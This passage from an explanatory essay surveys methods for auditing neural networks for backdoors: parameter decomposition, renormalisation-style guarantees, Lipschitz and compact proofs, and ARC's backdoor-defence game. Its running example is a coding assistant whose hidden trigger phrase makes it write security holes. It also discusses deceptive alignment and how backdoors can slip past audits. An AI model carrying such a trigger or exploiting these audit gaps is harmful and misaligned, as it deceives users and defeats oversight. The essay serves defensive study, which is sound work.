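The description in the "her" example becomes much more complex, growing from six pieces to 150. Stricter faithfulness targets can also make circuits larger. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that an IOI circuit in an ordinarily trained model reached 85–90% faithfulness fairly easily, but had to be much larger to close most of the remaining gap.

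It is harder to tell how much the adversarial masks reduce fidelity. When the language model used only the pieces with non-zero importance, its average loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level it had reached after 12% of its training. But the adversarial masks may not have caused this increase, since the loss was higher in a control run without them, especially when the unimportant pieces were almost entirely removed.

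Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method with transcoders, which replace a network's feed-forward layers with sparse approximations. When each transcoder received the original network's activations, as in its training, the best ones did better than the decomposition. One set raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the decomposition. But when transcoders trained this way received inputs containing one another's errors, the loss rose by 2.9–3.5. The decomposition's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. In this comparison, the decomposition, which was trained on many different removals, was somewhat less accurate under the best conditions but avoided a much larger increase in loss under others.

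### When almost everything becomes relevant

The decomposition is still far from meeting its own definition. Giving the adversarial optimizer more steps to choose the masks made the result much worse:

| Optimization steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

There are therefore combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal completely changes the output. Strictly speaking, at least some of those pieces are important.

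Bushnaq and colleagues argue that full robustness would be too demanding a requirement for a network with features in superposition, where the interference normally cancels for the most part. The 1,000 components that each contribute 0.01 could be such interference. A strict worst-case rule would have to mark most of them as important because an adversary could remove just the positive ones, but someone editing the model is unlikely to choose exactly that set. If every input has thousands of such components, a description that includes them is no longer coarse.

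They compromise by restricting the adversary. In the robustness tests, it had to use the same r's for a whole batch of 128 texts, so it couldn't easily exploit accidental interference in a single text. They suggest basing the required robustness on the removals someone might realistically make while studying or editing the model. This is reasonable for an editor, but an attacker who controls the input can deliberately choose features that interfere with one another.

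The restriction also reintroduces averaging, because the optimizer maximizes the mean divergence over the batch. A set of removals that adds 5 on one text and nothing on the other 127 raises the mean by only 0.04, so it ranks below a set that adds 0.1 on every text. The test is good at finding faults that affect many texts, but a fault that appears only with a rare trigger has little effect on the result.

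### Triggers that never appear

Causal importance has an advantage over variance because it is assessed separately for each input. On a request with the hidden phrase, the pieces that produce the security hole are important, however rare the phrase is. The penalty for keeping them and the error from dropping them both arise only on such requests, so rarity alone doesn't change which is larger.

But the function that predicts importance has to learn from examples. The language model's decomposition was trained on about 26 million passages of text. A phrase that occurs in one passage in a million would appear about 26 times, which may or may not be enough. If a phrase never appeared, the pieces of the model that handle it would seem unimportant even under adversarial masks, just as they would under ordinary ablation.

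Frequently used computations are difficult for a different reason. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader suggested that computations behind dangerous deception might be active on a large share of tokens after a model's final training. A reply in the LessWrong discussion acknowledged that the paper's method would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if the network used all of them on every token.

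Parameter decomposition keeps the rare computation that a sparse autoencoder loses, because its pieces and a remainder add up exactly to the original weights. A backdoor must therefore be somewhere among them. It could be in the remainder, which has an importance of zero by definition, or in the roughly 29,000 pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues classed as unused because their mean importance was below one in a million. A piece that was essential on one token in two million and unimportant on all others would be in that group.

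## Can a coarse description come with a guarantee about what it leaves out?

Testing a coarse description, even with adversarial masks, can reveal failures but can't rule them out. A guarantee requires a proof that the discarded details cannot change the outcome by more than a stated amount. Physicists have such proofs for some systems, and Greenspan and colleagues make the best case for seeking them for neural networks. So far, researchers have proved useful limits mainly for networks that are very small or perform poorly.

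### What the guarantee would state

Divide a network's internal state into a coarse part c, which the description keeps, and a fine part f, which it discards. Let X(c, f) be the observable, such as the probability that the coding assistant writes a security hole. The guarantee is then

|X(c, f) − X(c, f′)| ≤ ε, for all allowed values f and f′

Greenspan and colleagues want this guarantee to cover even improbable catastrophic changes in f. Suppose an auditor proved it with ε = 0.01. The assistant's hidden phrase raises the probability of a security hole from about 5% to 100%, so the network's response to the phrase would have to show up in c. The auditor could look for it there without knowing the phrase and ignore f.

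They consider a weaker, probabilistic version more achievable. One way to write it is

P(|X(c, f) − X(c)| > ε, given c) ≤ δ

where X(c) is the value that the coarse description predicts. This version is much less useful against backdoors. With δ at one in a million, a description that omits the hidden phrase could still satisfy it. And since δ holds only for ordinary inputs, the guarantee covers accidents but not deliberate misuse.

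### Why physics makes it plausible

In many physical systems, the influence of fine details fades quickly enough to add up to very little. Suppose a system has many levels of detail, and level k can shift the observable by at most 1/2ᵏ, whatever happens at that level. Everything beyond the tenth level can then shift it by at most

1/2¹¹ + 1/2¹² + 1/2¹³ + … = 1/1,024

Nobody has to know what those details are or how often they change.

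Physicists usually get such limits from locality, the short range of most interactions. If a coarse-graining scheme preserves locality, short-range fluctuations have only a limited effect on large-scale behaviour. The coarse variables then summarize everything about the finer ones that matters at larger scales, a property that Greenspan and colleagues call hierarchical conditional independence. Proofs exist for many idealized systems, and for some others physicists rely on experimental evidence.

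Even in physics, a poorly chosen coarse-graining scheme can lose the guarantee. For example, one can exactly eliminate some of the spins in a two-dimensional Ising model, but the remaining spins then interact over long distances. Cutting off those interactions restores locality, but the description no longer gives the observables exactly.

### A toy model, a tool and four ways to fail

Greenspan and colleagues cite sparse autoencoders as a precedent. Researchers first studied superposition in toy networks, then built autoencoders to find features in real ones. The agenda would likewise start with a "toy model of renormalisation", probably a small network trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy. Researchers could check whether the network learns the levels of that hierarchy and try to prove how much influence the finest levels have. A "general renormalisation tool" would then extract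 structure from real models at an adjustable level of detail, perhaps by applying the physicists' grid methods to graphs of a network's activations. Both the toy model and the tool are still proposals, although code for generating suitable hierarchical data already exists.

They also list four possible explanations for why discarding small components might damage performance or change another observable. The scheme may rank details in the wrong order, set the cutoff at the wrong level, or use a notion of relevance that doesn't suit the computation. Or it may have discarded a dangerously irrelevant feature, the counterpart of the quartic coupling in Fisher's magnets.

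Any of these failures would show that the researchers' assumptions do not match the network's structure. Identifying which one occurred could help improve the scheme or reveal conditions in which worst-case guarantees are "inherently out of reach". For dangerously irrelevant features in particular, Greenspan and colleagues stress the importance of choosing the right observables.

This is a sensible way to diagnose a failure that someone has noticed. But leaving out the feature for the hidden phrase does no visible damage on ordinary requests, so no one would notice a failure to diagnose. They also suggest disturbing the discarded directions and checking that the observables barely move. This check covers only the disturbances and inputs that someone tries, so researchers need the proof to rule out the rest.

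### Multiplying by the gain of every layer

The simplest proof uses the Lipschitz constant of each layer, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the remaining layers have constants L₁ to L_n, and the discarded part of the activation has length r, then removing it changes the output by at most

L₁ × L₂ × … × L_n × r

If each of 30 layers can at most double a distance, the bound for all 30 together is a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. For a discarded part of length 0.001, the proof then guarantees only that the output changes by at most about a million. To guarantee a change of at most 0.1, the discarded part would have to be shorter than about one ten-billionth, which makes the bound useless for any realistic coarse description.

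The true effect may be far smaller than the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, but together they leave every input unchanged. Thirty of these alternating layers still have a total gain of 1, while the bound is about a billion. The product matches the true gain only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, all the way through the network. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) says that a product of this kind can be very crude, and develops an alternative.

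Language models add another difficulty, because the standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded (*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, 2026).

Developers can instead enforce a limit on a model's sensitivity during training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes a 145-million-parameter language model whose output can change by at most ten times as much as its input. If the same limit held between an inner layer and the output, discarding a part of length 0.01 would be provably harmless for many purposes. But the model's accuracy on internet text was 21%, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline required letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. A guarantee would have to use that proven bound, even though the network is probably far less sensitive.

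### Proofs that use an explanation

A better bound has to account for how the layers fit together. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 very small transformers. Each had one layer with a single attention head, took four whole numbers from 0 to 63 as input, and had to output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

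The models attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copy whichever number they attend to. The largest singular value of the matrix that controls attention is about 7,800, and the next largest is about 13. A description that keeps only the leading singular direction therefore captures more than 99.99% of the matrix, measured by squared singular values.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs about the model's accuracy. Wherever the explanation left something out, the proof had to assume the values that would reduce accuracy most. They call this pessimal ablation. It is a stricter version of the adversarial masks used in parameter decomposition, because the proof has to cover every case, including those an optimizer might miss.

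Checking all 16.8 million sequences takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A proof that used part of the explanation took about 34 million and still guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%. Shorter proofs relied on more approximations. One took about 2 million operations and guaranteed 70%, and another, which handled attention with the least computation, guaranteed only 32%. The models were as accurate as before, so the guarantees fell only because the shorter proofs could rule out fewer possible errors.

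Even with the 95.3% guarantee, the model could have a backdoor, because the guarantee allows failure on nearly 800,000 sequences. An auditor could run those sequences directly in a toy model this small, but not in a language model.

### How small errors compound

The main obstacle was the leftover part of the attention matrix. It is a product of four smaller matrices, and what remains of each after removing its leading directions looks like noise. For one of the 151 models, Gross and colleagues compared several limits on how much the leftover part could change the relative attention paid to two numbers:

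| Method | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then use the product's largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 |
| Carry a limit on differences through the matrices one at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

The true figure is in the first row. The third method is a small-scale version of the layer-by-layer bound, and its result is 23 times too high after only four matrices. The last method's result is almost 1,500 times too high. Multiplying the matrices out is easy in a model this small, but no method that takes equally little computation exists for the many nonlinear layers of a large one.

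Gross and colleagues suspect that this problem is general. Errors in a real network may usually cancel, but there may be no short explanation of why, and without one a proof has to assume that they add up. The researchers suggest relaxing the worst-case requirement and estimating what typically happens, much as mechanistic estimators do.

As a check, they replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random values of similar size and repeated the calculation 100 times. The largest difference averaged 1.31, which is much closer to the real value of 1.85 than any of the proven limits, but still about four standard deviations too low. The leftovers were not quite random. Assuming they were would have underestimated their effect by about 30%, and in a safety guarantee an underestimate is more serious than an overestimate.

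### Is the guarantee circular?

The parts of the proofs that Gross and colleagues could not shorten seemed to correspond to the parts of the model they didn't understand. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which also cites two later papers on compact proofs, reports that an informative bound generally requires an explanation of the model's causal mechanism. This looks circular, because we discard details to avoid having to understand them, yet proving that they are harmless seems to require understanding them.

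A proof can partly avoid this circularity because it needs only some property that limits what the details can do, and that property may be much simpler than the details themselves. For the leftover attention, it helped to know that any two input numbers look similar along each remaining direction once the two leading ones are removed. This property does not describe what the leftovers compute, if they compute anything. Physicists likewise use locality to limit the effect of molecules without tracking any of them. However, nobody has found a property of large trained networks that works as well as locality does in physics.

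A failed proof is also hard to interpret. Suppose an auditor can show only that the discarded part changes the probability of a security hole by at most 100 percentage points, which is no limit at all. The discarded part might be harmless noise with a loose bound, or it might contain the response to the hidden phrase. If it contains that response, no correct proof could give a small ε, because the discarded part causes security holes. But the auditor would get the same result from a clean model, so the failure would not be evidence of a backdoor.

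### When a defender can win

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection method can find every possible backdoor, whatever description of the network it uses. This holds even if the defender has the triggering input. The result rules out a universal guarantee, but defenders may still succeed with restricted kinds of model.

To find out when, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, define a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

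1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from some class.
2. Chance picks the trigger, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

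The defender therefore judges one input at a time, as a monitor would during deployment, and does not have to certify the function in advance.

If computing power is unlimited, the result depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Up to a constant factor in the second term, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

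the larger of ½ and 1 − VC × ε

The defender's winning strategy is to run the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, learn a new function from the answers, and check whether the two functions agree on the input in question. A sample of that size misses all the altered inputs about four times in five, and the new function then usually gives the original answer. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the result reliable. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in 100 million, each sample contains 20 million inputs and the defender loses at most about 0.015% of the time.

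Rarity helps the defender in this game. A function from a simple class can't easily differ from another on only a handful of inputs, so a very rare backdoor stands out, but it doesn't in a flexible class. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least about as large as its number of weights. If a network has a billion weights and the trigger appears once in a million inputs, the formula doesn't guarantee that the defender will do better than chance.

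The general strategy is also far too slow to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class, but nobody expects a fast algorithm to learn neural networks in general.

### Defences that look at the mechanism

Defence can be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and outputs the answer at the leaf it reaches. Christiano and colleagues show that, for random inputs, a defender only needs to count the tests the tree applied and raise an alarm if there were too many.

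With a limit of 20 questions, for example, a leaf at that depth catches about one random input in a million. If the trigger reached a leaf within the limit in both the original tree and the backdoored one, the two trees would disagree on at least one input in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). A rarer backdoor must involve a deeper leaf in one of the trees. If the original tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input goes past 20 questions in it less than 0.1% of the time, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree, and the alarm goes off.

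Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. Its warning sign is the use of a path that ordinary inputs hardly ever take, and PCA with a variance cutoff discards such paths.

A backdoor need not have a rare path. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on only one input, yet on random inputs every part of the formula receives every combination of values at least one time in eight. A defender would therefore not find the backdoor by looking for unusual activity in individual parts, or by ranking the parts by how rarely they are active. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare part, so a defence might still work if it could find the right rewrite.

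All these results assume that the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could play exactly symmetrical roles, and the defender could do no better than guess. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well only while it detects signs that it is in training. They acknowledge that nothing in deceptive alignment corresponds to a random choice of trigger. They also doubt defences that rely on learning a replacement, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive system.

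### Recording the structure during training

The game leaves out the advantage a defender gains from knowing how a model was made. Christiano and colleagues note that even their hardest case becomes easy for a defender who has seen the information used to build the function. The developer of a language model has the training data and can save the weights at every stage of training.

ARC's plan to update its estimator's advice at every training step uses this advantage by, in effect, recording the structure that training adds. One of its researchers gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned without human data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce the entire network, and they take up far less space than its weights. But rerunning the training is very slow, so a useful record would also need longer descriptions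 that are faster to use.

For the assistant's backdoor, such a record might show that the weights changed unusually when training reached the tampered examples. An auditor would then have a lead without having to guess the phrase. But ARC is still looking for good toy examples, and the same researcher says it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing to find them.

The record also has to be complete and accurate. A company that trains its own model can arrange this, but someone who downloads finished weights usually can't. If an attacker edits the weights after training, the record no longer matches the model.

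### Do trained networks hide things?

The cryptographic limit concerns functions that somebody designed to resist inspection. Ordinary training has no such designer, and Christiano and colleagues agree that it is unlikely to produce anything like their hardest case. This is a good reason not to treat the limit as proof that auditing is hopeless. The argument is strongest when an attacker only tampers with the training data, because gradient descent then determines how the network implements the backdoor. In the Gaperon models, the backdoor reused attention heads that also handle ordinary French and German. The argument is much weaker when an untrusted supplier provides the finished weights.

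A network can also be hard to read without anyone intending it. Christiano and colleagues think that informal obfuscation is much more plausible than the cryptographic kind, and researchers still struggle to reverse-engineer networks that nobody tried to disguise. If developers keep training a model until their tools detect no fault, they may remove the fault or may only move it to where the tools can't detect it.

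A guarantee could fail on inputs chosen by an attacker, even if the weights contain nothing malicious. A proof for naturally trained networks would probably have to assume that leftover errors are roughly independent and mostly cancel. That may be true on typical requests, but an attacker can search for the exceptions, as with adversarial images.
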